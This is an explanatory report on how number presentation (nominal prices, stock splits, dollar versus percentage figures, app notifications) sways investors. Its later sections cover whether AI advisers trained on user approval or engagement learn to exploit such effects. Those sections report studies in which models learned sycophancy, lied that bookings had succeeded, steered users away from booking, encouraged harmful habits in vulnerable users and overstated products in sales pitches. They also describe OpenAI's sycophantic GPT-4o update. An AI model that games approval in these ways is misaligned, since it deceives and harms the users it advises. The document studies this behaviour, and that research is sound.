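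Most predictably, nominal figures make long-term gains look larger when prices are rising, and can make a real loss look like a gain. A bank's adviser could truthfully tell a customer that $10,000 in a 4% savings account will be $10,400 in a year. If inflation is 5%, that will buy what $9,905 buys now. The gap grows over longer periods. At 3% inflation, a pension projection of $500,000 in thirty years is worth about $206,000 in today's money. The direction of the effect follows from the arithmetic, so a firm that wants a product to look more rewarding can tell which figure to show without running an experiment.

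It is less certain how much the larger figure changes decisions, but the American house rankings, the Zurich price-setting games and the Danish portfolios all suggest an effect in the same direction. This effect favours sellers of deposits and bonds, whose nominal value is steady. It less clearly helps a trading app, since the German clients of the 1920s responded to inflation by selling shares.

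Describing a contract in real terms had a strong effect in New Jersey, but Mees and Franses detected no effect in Beijing. For percentages, daily payments and forecasts, the direction of the effect may depend on how well the customer knows the unit, so an adviser could not exploit these effects by applying one rule to everyone.

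## How share prices, stock splits and app displays sway retail investors

The price of one share is as arbitrary as the unit in which a fund states its fee, and a stock split changes it overnight on a date known in advance. Researchers can therefore observe how investors respond to a purely nominal change with real money at stake, instead of asking people about hypothetical houses and pay rises. Regulators have also run large randomised experiments on trading apps, but most of these test what catches investors' attention more than how they read numbers.

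### What option prices reveal

The nominal price illusion is a belief about the future, so testing for it requires a record of what investors expect. Birru and Wang (2016), in *Nominal price illusion*, used option prices as that record. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date, and a put option gives the right to sell at a fixed price. If a share trades at $100, a call at $120 pays off only if the share climbs above $120, and a put at $80 only if it falls below $80. When traders pay more for such calls relative to such puts, they are giving more weight to a big rise.

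Researchers can combine the prices of several options on the same share to measure expected skewness, or how lopsided the possible returns are. A lottery ticket has high positive skewness because it nearly always loses a little and very occasionally wins a lot. The measure does not depend mechanically on the share price, so a split alone should not change it.

An early draft of Birru and Wang's *Nominal Price Illusion* (2012) covers 2,094 splits of US shares between 1996 and 2011, which cut the average price from $76 to about $39. On the day a split took effect, expected skewness (how far investors expect returns to lean towards large gains) rose by 0.31, or more than 40%, and it was still higher months later. It did not change on the day the company announced the split. A company might split its shares when it expects to do well, but investors would learn that from the announcement, so the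 timing indicates that they responded mainly to the new price.

Actual skewness moved in the opposite direction, falling from 0.378 in the year before a split to 0.151 in the year after. The fall was predictable, because companies tend to split their shares after a long run of gains, and similar companies that had not split had much the same skewness afterwards. Birru and Wang also studied 158 reverse splits, in which a company merges several shares into one higher-priced share. After these, expected skewness fell sharply and actual skewness rose.

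The 40% is a change in lopsidedness, not in expected returns. Option prices usually reflect more fear of crashes than hope of sudden gains, so the measure was negative on average for these companies, at about −0.69, and the split made it less negative. Option prices also include what people will pay to insure against losses, so they are an imperfect measure of beliefs, though this matters less when comparing one day with the next.

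Birru and Wang found a similar error across all shares with traded options. Low-priced shares did have somewhat more lottery-like returns, but option traders behaved as if the link with price were more than twice as strong as it was. Penny stocks don't explain the result. Ross (2016), in *Nominal Price Illusion (Digest Summary)*, noted that Birru and Wang left out shares priced below $10 in the published version and still found the jump on the day of a split.

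Another possibility is that people like cheap options as well as cheap shares. *Cheap Options Are Expensive* attributes the high prices of options on low-priced shares to demand pressure, which is stronger when more investors are inattentive. This demand would produce Birru and Wang's pattern only if it favoured calls over puts. Birru and Wang did find that people traded more calls relative to puts when the underlying share price was low, which they interpreted as optimism.

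It is harder to say whether investors who buy low-priced shares earn less as a result. In *The Nominal Price Premium*, Birru and Wang (2016) found that share price alone did not predict returns. They argued that risk hides the effect, because investors pay less for riskier companies and on average earn more from them. They therefore estimated each share's price from the company's assets, book value, earnings and dividends per share. Shares with the highest estimated prices beat those with the lowest by about 0.85% a month, after adjusting for common risk factors. The gap is large, but it depends on an estimated price that no investor sees, and the accounting figures used to calculate that price may predict returns for other reasons.

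Birru and Wang found that returns after splits were unusually high for a while and then unusually low, as one would expect if buyers had bid the shares up too far. Older work by Desai and Jain, cited in *Market Reactions to Stock Splits* (Duffy, Rabanal and Rud, 2023), found shares ahead by about 7% one year after a split and 12% after three. An investor who bought after a split because the share looked cheap may have had a mistaken reason for buying and still not lost money.

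### Reacting in dollars instead of percentages

Investors can also misjudge how much news should move a share price. Shue and Townsend (2019), in *Can the Market Multiply and Divide?*, gave the example of two otherwise identical companies with the same total value, one with $20 shares and the other with $30 shares. Both hire a highly skilled chief executive. An investor who remembers that similar news once added $1 to another company's share price might expect each of these shares to rise by $1. That would be a 5% gain for the $20 share but only 3.3% for the $30 share, although the news is worth the same to both companies.

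Shue and Townsend's model allows for people who think partly in dollars and partly in percentages:

return = δ × (η ÷ *P*)^θ

Here δ is the return that the news justifies, *P* is the share price, and η is the price at which someone thinking in dollars would happen to get the right answer. The exponent θ runs from 0 (thinking only in percentages) to 1 (thinking only in dollars). Suppose some news justifies a 4% rise, η is $25 and θ is 0.4. A $25 share rises by the correct 4%, but a $50 share rises by only about 3%.

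In US market data, a share with twice the price of another had 20–30% lower volatility, meaning its returns swung less from day to day. This puts θ in the formula between about 0.3 and 0.5, so investors as a group behaved as though they were a third to a half of the way towards thinking purely in dollars.

Company size doesn't seem to explain this pattern, although small companies tend to have both low share prices and volatile returns. The link between price and volatility was just as strong after Shue and Townsend controlled for size, and it also held among the largest companies. Most of the link between size and volatility disappeared once the researchers controlled for price.

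Splits again provide the cleanest test. Volatility rose by about 30% right after two-for-one splits and was still above its old level six months later. The increase varied with the size of the split, as the theory predicts, and volatility fell after reverse splits. Neither small investors nor institutions changed their trading dramatically on the day of the split, and turnover (the proportion of a company's shares that changes hands) fell. This is evidence against the idea that speculators attracted by the lower price caused the increase. Shue and Townsend thought turnover fell because some people trade a fixed number of shares whatever the price. Someone who always buys 20 shares will spend half as much after a two-for-one split.

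They also compared companies whose profits had beaten or missed analysts' forecasts by similar amounts. The lower a company's share price before the announcement, the more the price moved afterwards.

Shue and Townsend suspected that displays contribute to investors' habit of thinking about price changes in dollars. For decades *The Wall Street Journal* printed only dollar changes in share prices, the iPhone's built-in stocks app has shown dollar changes by default, and the tickers on the television channel CNBC routinely show them. The study did not test whether such displays encourage people to think in dollars or only reflect that they already do.

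Thinking in dollars makes good news about a low-priced share look better and bad news look worse. It does not make the share more attractive in general, so someone who wanted to use it to sell the share would have to wait for good news. People can also make the opposite error and think in percentages when the dollar amount matters. Shoppers may cross town for $10 off a cheap product but not for $10 off an expensive one, although the $10 is worth the same. A percentage can also hide the cost of a fee, which investors pay in dollars, but for a change in a share's price the dollar figure is the misleading one.

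### Companies already choose prices that investors like

If investors favour certain share prices, companies can supply them by splitting their shares. Baker, Greenwood and Wurgler (2009) found in *Catering through Nominal Share Prices* that US companies did this between 1963 and 2006. Splits were far more common in some years than in others, with 46 in 1970, when fewer than 2% of listed firms split their shares, and 780 in 1983, when well over 10% did.

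Baker and colleagues compared how much investors paid, relative to book value, for companies with low share prices and companies with high ones. When investors paid relatively more for low-priced shares, more companies split their shares, and they split to lower prices. Measures of this kind explained up to 30% of the yearly variation in how often companies split, and up to 52% of the variation in the prices they chose. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, split its shares nine times between 1980 and 2004, to nine different prices from $15 to $88. It chose lower prices when investors were paying more for low-priced shares.

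To do this, managers only had to believe that share prices mattered to investors, and Baker and colleagues accepted that some managers might have been catering to a preference that did not exist. But low-priced shares tended to earn poor returns compared with high-priced ones after periods when splits were frequent and post-split prices were low. Companies therefore seem to have supplied more low-priced shares when investors were overpaying for them.

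Fund managers have used the same idea in marketing. In *The Nominal Price Premium*, Birru and Wang listed several firms, including Fidelity and Royce, that had launched funds investing mainly in shares below a certain price, typically between $15 and $35. The funds' prospectuses often reinforced the idea that such shares have more room to rise. Warren Buffett, by contrast, has said he never split Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, which trade for hundreds of thousands of dollars each, because he did not want to attract people hoping to get rich quickly.

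Long before AI, companies chose share prices so that investors would value their business more highly, which comes close to exploiting a presentation effect. They learned from slow and noisy feedback, since even Applied Materials, which split its stock often, did so only nine times in 24 years. By contrast, a trading app can compare two displays on thousands of customers in a day.

### Illusion or affordability

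*Stock splits and stupidity*, an essay from the asset manager Acadian, compares a split to a grocery store replacing $6 gallons of milk with $3 half-gallons. The milk is no cheaper per gallon, but a shopper with only $4 can now buy some. Small investors might prefer low-priced shares for the same practical reason.

China's stock market makes this easier to study because investors there must buy at least 100 shares at a time. Buying a stock priced at 300 yuan therefore takes at least 30,000 yuan, or 30% of a 100,000-yuan portfolio. In *Retail Investors and Momentum*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) examined the accounts of 103,113 customers of a Chinese broker, comparing small investors (portfolios under 200,000 yuan) with large ones (over 500,000 yuan). Small investors were 53.5% less likely to hold shares in the highest-priced tenth of the market than shares in the middle, compared with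 20.7% for large investors.

When companies with high-priced shares split them, participation rose by 25.7% among small investors and 10.7% among large ones, and it rose more when the split was bigger. Du and colleagues took this as evidence that affordability explained the rise, but people who mistake a low price for a bargain might also respond more to a bigger split.

Two of their other findings are harder to explain by illusion. When the exchange suspended trading in a share that small investors held, locking up some of their money, those investors became less likely to buy high-priced shares but no less likely to buy low-priced ones. And as expensive shares rose further, small investors held less of them directly but more through mutual funds, which can easily afford 100 shares, so the investors evidently did not dislike the companies.

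Affordability largely explains who buys high-priced shares in China, and may partly explain why small investors rush to buy after splits in the United States. It does not explain why option traders expected more lottery-like returns on the day of a split, or why the same profit announcement moves low-priced shares more than high-priced ones.

### An experiment that points the other way

Researchers using market data cannot fully separate the effect of a share's price from differences between companies with high and low share prices, or between the people who buy them. In *Stock Price Level Effect*, Borsboom and Füllbrunn (2021) removed both problems by inventing the shares and assigning prices at random to 900 US retail investors recruited online.

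The main experiment had 450 participants. Each saw charts of seven shares, rated each one's risk, forecast its price in three months and decided how much of $10,000 in experimental money to put into it. One group saw low prices, such as $2.31, and another saw the same charts with prices 100 times higher, such as $231 (ten times higher for two of the shares). Participants received a small fee and a bonus that depended on one of their investments, for an average of $1.56.

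If investors thought cheap shares had more room to grow, those who saw low prices should have made higher forecasts. Their forecasts averaged about one percentage point higher, a difference well within the range of chance, and the groups saw the shares as equally risky. But people who saw high prices invested about $500 more per share, or 25% more, which is the opposite of what the illusion would suggest.

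Participants used a slider that showed both the amount invested and the number of shares. Someone who wanted to invest $6,000 in a $794 share had to choose between seven shares for $5,558 and eight for $6,352, and people seem to have favoured the larger number. So Borsboom and Füllbrunn let a third group buy hundredths of a share. This group still invested about $380 more than those who saw low prices, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers write in the abstract that the effect disappeared, but in the discussion they write, more accurately, that fractions reduced it without eliminating it.

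Hiding the number of shares had a bigger effect. In a follow-up with another 450 investors, the slider showed only the amount of money. The gap in the amount invested between high-priced and low-priced shares fell to less than $200 with whole shares and less than $100 with fractions, and neither gap was statistically significant. Much of the original effect seems to have come from displaying an uninformative share count. Eight shares feels like a smaller holding than 800, even if both cost the same.

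These results seriously challenge the nominal price illusion, but they do not refute it. Participants gave a median forecast, and a person can think a share is more likely to triple without changing that forecast. The forecasting slider also stopped at twice the current price, so nobody could predict a tripling. Each participant saw only one version of each price, so nobody saw a $231 share become a $2.31 share, and a share may look cheap mainly to people who remember what it used to cost.

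Duffy and colleagues ran a laboratory market in which participants traded two assets over 15 periods and had enough information to calculate exactly what each was worth. After the fifth period, one asset split two for one. Its value per unit fell from 204 to 105, but its market price did not fall far enough and remained too high for the next five periods. The price of the other asset, which did not split, stayed close to its true value. The assets were not shares in a company, so traders could not have taken the split as a hint about a company's prospects. Duffy and colleagues also found weak evidence that prices were too low at first after a reverse split.

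The overpricing after the split faded in the last five periods, which gives some support to the idea that markets correct such errors. Participants who did better on a test of whether people check an intuitive but wrong answer also made offers closer to the true value. Nobody can calculate a share's value so precisely in a real market, so the correction could easily be slower.

### What fractional shares change

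Several US brokers, including Fidelity, Robinhood and Vanguard, now let customers buy part of a share. A customer with $50 can invest it in a company whatever its share price, so affordability is no longer a good reason to wait for a split. Companies still split their shares, as Amazon, Apple and Tesla have in recent years. Duffy and colleagues counted 210 splits and 235 reverse splits on the New York Stock Exchange between 2012 and 2021.

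Fractional trading should help show whether small investors buy after a stock split because the shares seem cheaper or because they can now afford one. If they rush to buy at a broker that already sold them fractions, they are probably responding to the lower price itself or to the attention that a split brings. If only customers of brokers that don't sell fractions rush to buy, affordability is the better explanation.

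Fractional trading can still expose investors to share prices, because an app can let someone invest exactly $50 and then tell them that they own 0.2 shares of one company or 25 shares of another. The follow-up experiment suggests that showing only the $50 would do more to prevent the error than fractional trading alone. An AI adviser that answers in words can likewise give only the dollar amount or include the number of shares each time it describes a purchase.

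### Notifications, rewards and flashing prices

Besides displaying prices, trading apps send notifications, rank traders against each other, award points and have celebrated trades with digital confetti. Most randomised experiments on apps have tested extra features like these.

Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024), in *Digital engagement practices*, ran the largest of these experiments for the FCA, with 9,140 people. Participants traded invented investments for five minutes and could earn money from a dull typing task instead. One group used a plain app, and the others each had one added feature:

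- Pop-up notifications reported price movements in medium- and high-risk investments, with wording such as "Is it time to buy or sell?"
- A prize draw gave participants points for buying, and more points meant a better chance of winning £10. It was worth about a tenth of a penny to each person.
- Prices flashed green when they rose and red when they fell.
- A leaderboard ranked each participant against earlier traders.

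The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC, 2022), the investment regulator for Canada's most populous province, used a simulated market with $10,000 in play money. Its first trial had 2,430 participants and tested awarding points for trading and showing a list of the most-traded shares. A second trial, which the OSC describes in *Gamification Revisited*, had 3,509 participants and tested social features. Some of these features promoted particular shares, for instance through invented posts attributed to other traders.

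| Feature | Experiment | Number of trades | What people traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Gathergood and colleagues | +11% | More trades in the riskiest investments |
| Points and prize draw | Gathergood and colleagues | +12% | More trades in the riskiest investments |
| Flashing prices | Gathergood and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change |
| Leaderboard | Gathergood and colleagues | No clear change | 6% more shares bought |
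| Points worth a few cents | OSC, first trial | +39% | – |
| List of most-traded shares | OSC, first trial | No increase | 14% more likely to trade listed shares |
| Feed of traders' posts | OSC, second trial | No clear change | 12% more trading in promoted shares |
| Copying a successful trader | OSC, second trial | No clear change | 18% more trading in promoted shares |
| Leaderboard | OSC, second trial | −14% | – |

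The results vary a good deal even for similar features. Points worth almost nothing raised trading in both regulators' experiments, but the increase was three times as large in the OSC's, perhaps because the British experiment charged a 2% fee on each trade. A leaderboard reduced trading in the second Canadian trial, which surprised the OSC. An operator would therefore have to test whether a feature works, as many firms do.

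None of the four features in the British experiment made people's portfolios riskier on average or clearly worsened their returns. Extra trades did cost money, but five minutes of random price movements would have hidden a loss of that size. All four features drew people away from the typing task, so they completed 8% to 25% fewer items and earned less from it. Although the features drew more attention to trading, people with flashing prices opened the information on risk and past performance less often, 11.2 times on average compared with 12.3.

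Evidence from real apps mostly links notifications to more trading. Gathergood and colleagues cite research by Moss, who found that alerts about price movements of 5% or more raised trading on Robinhood by 25% just after customers received them. The FCA's *Playing the market* later used trading records from several platforms. As Finance Magnates reported in *FCA’s Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws*, apps with more such features tended to have younger and lower-income users, who traded more and often earned lower returns. The features may have caused some of these differences, but people who already liked to trade may also have chosen apps with more of them.

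### Attention and nominal presentation are different

A notification can make someone trade without misleading them about any number, by drawing their attention to a particular share at a particular time. The list of most-traded shares worked similarly, changing what people bought but not how often they traded. Both are effective ways to steer investors, but they provide little evidence about whether someone would choose differently if an app showed the same gain as $2 instead of 4%.

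Flashing prices came closest to changing only how the facts looked, and they had no clear effect on trading across the whole sample. The prize draw also used large numbers for small amounts, since participants won 1,000 points at a time and each award was worth a tiny fraction of a penny. People might have traded less if the same award had been shown as one point, but the experiment did not test this. The OSC noted that people tend to overvalue the points they collect.

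Borsboom and Füllbrunn cite an experiment by Costa, which found that demand for higher-priced shares was about 24.5% greater when gains were shown as amounts of money rather than percentages. This fits the arithmetic, since the same percentage gain is more dollars on a higher-priced share.

A US robo-adviser, an automated investment service, also showed customers the estimated tax in dollars just before they changed their portfolios. According to its operator, customers shown a tax of $5 or more were 62% less likely to go through with the change. The estimate probably gave many of them new information, so this was not purely a presentation effect either. But it suggests that a well-timed dollar figure can reduce trading as well as encourage it.

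The same is true of game-like features. A third OSC study, which Mondo Visione announced in *Ontario Securities Commission Publishes Research On Using Gamification To Improve Investor Outcomes*, tested four of them on more than 4,000 Canadians in a simulated market. All four increased portfolio diversification, by 3.5% to 4.5%, according to TradeInformer's *Canadian regulator’s study shows gamification can improve retail investor behaviour*. The effects were modest, but they support the hope that a firm could use such tools to benefit its customers.

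### Which way the effects push, and whom

A low share price probably brings in more small investors, because stock splits attract them, whether by making the shares seem like a better deal or by making them easier to afford. But it probably also reduces how much some of them spend, because people who think in numbers of shares put less money into low-priced ones. The best wording for an operator may therefore depend on how it is paid. A broker that earns money on each trade might gain by drawing attention to a low price, while a firm that earns a percentage of what customers invest might gain more by showing a small number of shares and letting customers round up. Nobody appears to have tested either tactic in a real app.

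The people most affected seem to be those with less financial knowledge. In an experiment by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican, described by the OSC, confetti, badges and encouraging messages led people to hold a risky asset 14% longer before selling. The effect was less than half as strong for those whose financial literacy was one standard deviation higher. Gathergood and colleagues found that flashing prices and leaderboards raised trading more among people with low financial literacy, an effect partly hidden by the weak average results for those two features. Shue and Townsend found that the link between share price and volatility was weaker in companies where institutional investors held more of the shares, though they did not find that it vanished.

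In the British experiment, every feature except flashing prices led participants aged 18 to 34 to finish trading with riskier portfolios, although the sample as a whole showed no such change. Many new users of trading apps are in this age group. The evidence on gender is conflicting. In the experiment, notifications and the prize draw raised trading more among women than men, but Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam found in a large broker's records that notifications led people to trade with more borrowed money, and that the effect was largest among younger, less experienced men.

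## Whether training on approval or engagement teaches a model to exploit presentation

If users react slightly better to one true description of a fund than to another, an AI adviser trained on their reactions should come to favour the description they like better. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much less clear that people's reactions to financial advice differ in this way, or that any real AI adviser has learned to favour one description over another from such reactions.

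### How training amplifies a small difference

In an invented example, many savers with $50,000 each ask a model about a fund that charges 1% a year. The model states the fee as "1%" in half of its answers and as "$500 a year" in the other half. Users approve of 60% of the answers that give the percentage and 55% of those that give the dollar amount.

Developers rarely train for reward alone, because the model can drift into strange text that happens to score well. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and look for the highest value of:

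average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The problem has an exact solution:

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β)

- *x* is the user's question and *y* is one possible answer.
- π_ref(*y* | *x*), the reference policy, is the probability that the starting model gives that answer.
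- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for the answer, which in this example is the share of users who approve of it.
- β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. A smaller β lets the model move further in pursuit of reward.
- π\*(*y* | *x*), the optimal policy, is the probability of the answer after ideal training. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities of all the answers must still add up to 1.

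For any two answers to the same question, this means that training multiplies the odds of one over the other by exp(difference in reward ÷ β). With a gap of 0.05 and β = 0.05, the multiplier is exp(1), or about 2.7, and the percentage rises from 50% of answers to 73%. With β = 0.01 it is exp(5), or about 148, and the percentage appears in 99% of answers. The result also depends on how often the model used the format to begin with:

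| Answers using "1%" before training | After training with β = 0.05 | After training with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% |
| 1% | 3% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If β were 0.01, even a gap of two percentage points in approval would raise a wording's share of answers from 50% to 88%. These values of β are only illustrative, though. Multiplying every reward and β by ten would change nothing, so a value of β means little unless we know how the developer scores answers. The example shows that training can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty, but not how often it does.

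Answers also differ in length, tone and accuracy, which probably matter far more to users than the format of a fee. In the formula, these qualities do not protect the saver if they are unrelated to the format, because they cancel out of the odds and the fee still appears as a percentage in 73% of answers. Real training is less exact, because a developer has a limited number of ratings and a small effect can be obscured by larger ones.

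As when a firm keeps whichever wording sells best, nobody has to intend the result.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same formula (with β defined as the reciprocal) to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users even when they are wrong. They proved that training makes any behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the exponential term across the starting model's answers. The proof covers fee formats as well as flattery. They also showed that the change is small when the starting model almost always, or almost never, behaves that way.

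Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from a larger number of replies made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and made the replies more truthful on the rest.

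As that second result shows, training amplifies whatever people reward. If savers prefer to see a fee in dollars, training will produce more answers in dollars. The experiment also shows that a firm can get much the same effect without retraining the model. If a model uses percentages half the time and the firm always shows the highest-scoring of four otherwise identical answers, a slightly higher score for percentages will put them in 94% of the answers customers see.

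### What would have to be true of financial advice

A model can learn a flattering fee format in this way only if users react differently to the two formats, the reward reflects that difference, the model varies its wording, and no stronger training signal penalises the format that users prefer.

Variation is probably the easiest of these to satisfy. Percentages and dollar amounts are both ordinary ways to state a fee, so a model will use each some of the time unless its operator imposes a template.

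Users' reactions are harder to judge, because experiments on money illusion and share prices measured what people chose, not how they rated an explanation. This difference is unimportant if a trading app rewards its adviser for purchases, since any wording that increases purchases also increases the reward. It could matter a great deal if the reward is a user's thumbs-up. A saver might approve of a fee stated as "$500 a year" because it is clearer, and then decide against the fund. Training on approval would then favour the dollar format even though training on sales would favour the percentage. No published study appears to have asked people to rate two pieces of financial advice that differed only in how they stated a price or fee.

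*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the broader question of whether people's ratings track the quality of financial advice. Each participant played an investor with particular preferences, such as steady dividends, discussed four companies with an AI adviser, and then ranked them as investments. A financial expert had already scored how well each company suited the investor, so the researchers could measure how closely the participant's ranking matched the expert's, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

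Thirty-one participants each tried two versions of the adviser, which the researchers had instructed to act either extroverted or conscientious. The extroverted version gave worse guidance, with an average match of 0.12 compared with 0.26, but participants were more willing to use it, scoring it 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.9. It used more positive language, and Takayanagi and colleagues observed that it emphasized an investment's strengths while overlooking serious drawbacks. The conscientious version sounded less certain and gave a more balanced picture.

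A second group of 29 compared an adviser that knew their preferences with one that did not. The better-informed adviser produced much better rankings (0.31 compared with 0.11), but participants rated the two about the same on nearly every question, including trust. When the adviser had misunderstood someone's preferences, the match fell to −0.23, meaning these participants tended to prefer the less suitable shares.

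A reward built from these ratings would have been a poor guide to quality, and in the personality comparison it would have favored the worse adviser. But the study was small and used an eight-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. The abstract reports greater satisfaction with the extroverted adviser, but the difference (5.6 versus 5.3) could easily be chance. The two versions also differed in what they left out as well as in phrasing, so participants may have been reacting to missing information rather than presentation.

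Rewarding a model for what investors do may be no better than rewarding it for what they say. In *Conv-FinRe*, a test of how well language models recommend shares, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) pointed out that investors' actions in volatile markets can be short-sighted and conflict with their long-term goals. They therefore gave models separate scores for predicting a person's choices and for suiting that person's stated tolerance for risk. A developer that rewards an adviser for purchases measures only the person's choices, not whether the advice suits their tolerance for risk.

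### What models learned from simulated users

In 2024, Williams and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on training for user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Another language model simulated the users and scored each reply. The researchers trained the model to respond more like it had in the highest-scoring conversations and less like it had in the lowest-scoring ones, then repeated this with new conversations until the scores stopped rising.

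They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What raised the simulated user's rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Help with bookings | Not hearing that the booking system had failed | To lie that the booking had worked, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Taking the action, which the simulation made pleasant | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
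| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Money came up only indirectly, in conversations about gambling and overspending. The starting model hardly ever showed the harmful behaviour outside the setting on risky actions, but the behaviour appeared after a few rounds of training. This suggests that a wording can be rare at first and still become dominant, as the percentage wording does in the fee example when it starts at 10% or 1% of answers and β is 0.01.

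In most of these experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour with their ratings, which is unrealistic. So for the therapy-style conversations, Williams and colleagues reduced the share of these vulnerable users to as little as 2%. Before each conversation, the model received a short profile of the user, and the vulnerable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in these users while giving everyone else suitable advice. It still did so when the profiles did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

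An AI financial adviser would have far better information, such as a customer's age, balance and trading history. If some customers approve of an answer because it makes a fee look small and others want to see the full cost, a model could learn to present the fee the way each group prefers.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing in examples from two standard safety datasets, but this did little even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Such datasets mostly teach a model to avoid dangerous or abusive content, so training on them would be even less likely to stop it from stating a correct fee in an unhelpful unit.

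Filtering worked somewhat better. Before training, Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations that seemed harmful. This often reduced the problem, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter caught false statements but missed this steering, and a filter that checks whether an adviser's figures are correct would also miss steering.

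Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before replying. They nearly always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being, even though training never rewarded that reasoning. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches an answer, so this is weak evidence about what the model was "trying" to do. But it suggests that a developer could not rule out exploitation by checking a model's reasoning for bad motives.

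The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. But all these models are now old, and Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would like. Their results are good evidence that training produces behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour aimed at a small minority of users. They cannot show that real investors reward misleading presentation.

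### Learning to sell

A later experiment used a more commercial task and included a test on real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. The model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities said which they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches, and another also taught it to predict the customers' comments.

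El and Zou used GPT-4o to judge whether the pitches misrepresented the products. With the training method that included customers' comments, misrepresentation rose from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches for Llama and from 0.9% to 1.3% for Qwen. The abstract reports the Llama increase as a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is correct but makes a rare problem sound common. Qwen's extra false claims brought almost no benefit, since its trained pitches won only about 50.5% of comparisons with its original ones.

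Llama became more persuasive after this training. Real people compared its pitches from before and after, and preferred the later version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The share of pitches in which the judge found misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain that preference. Unless the judge missed a great many false claims, most of the improvement must have come from things like emphasis, tone and the choice of details.

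This may be the closest published research has come to showing a model learn better presentation from customers' choices. But it doesn't isolate the effect of presentation, because the two pitches could mention different facts, and a pitch might have won because it was clearer or more complete. The customers were also simulated and had no money to lose.

Training on engagement can change tone in a similar way. *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (2025) describes a conversational recommender system trained on a mix of simulated engagement, sentiment and coherence. After training, it used more positive language and tended to suggest more relevant items. The change in tone is not very surprising, since sentiment was part of the reward, and such training is supposed to improve recommendations.

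### What happened when OpenAI used real ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused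 too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

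This is the best evidence that the mechanism can operate in a product with real users. It also supports the idea that a stronger signal can limit it, since the problem appeared when the main reward lost influence. It does not show how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no experiment that separated their effects.

Sycophancy of this kind is also unusually visible. Within two days, OpenAI could tell from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. If an update had instead made the model state fund fees as percentages in 73% of answers rather than 50%, few users would have had reason to complain. The change would have looked like a small improvement in a test comparing approval of the two versions.

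Some developers have since become warier of such ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how a team improved chatbots already in public use, reports that models trained to predict a thumbs-up, or whether a user would continue chatting, were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up while exchanging thanks and pleasantries at the end of a conversation, so the prediction favoured flattery. They also tended to rate the final answer but not a clarifying question, which favoured long answers over questions. The predictions also relied too heavily on whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation.

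In financial advice, a reward this noisy might miss a small difference between fee formats, which would protect users. But an adviser that learned to skip clarifying questions would know less about what a customer needed, and could do more damage that way than by choosing a flattering unit. The team still used the ratings to help rank candidate answers, and according to Shapira and colleagues' mathematics, choosing the highest-ranked answers pushes a model in the same direction as training on the reward.

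### Training against a model of human choices

The work on chatbots leaves open whether a machine could find weaknesses in human decisions without being told about them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested this with simple games. They first trained a neural network on records of ordinary play to predict how people play a game. Then they trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first towards a chosen outcome, and let the adversary play against new people.

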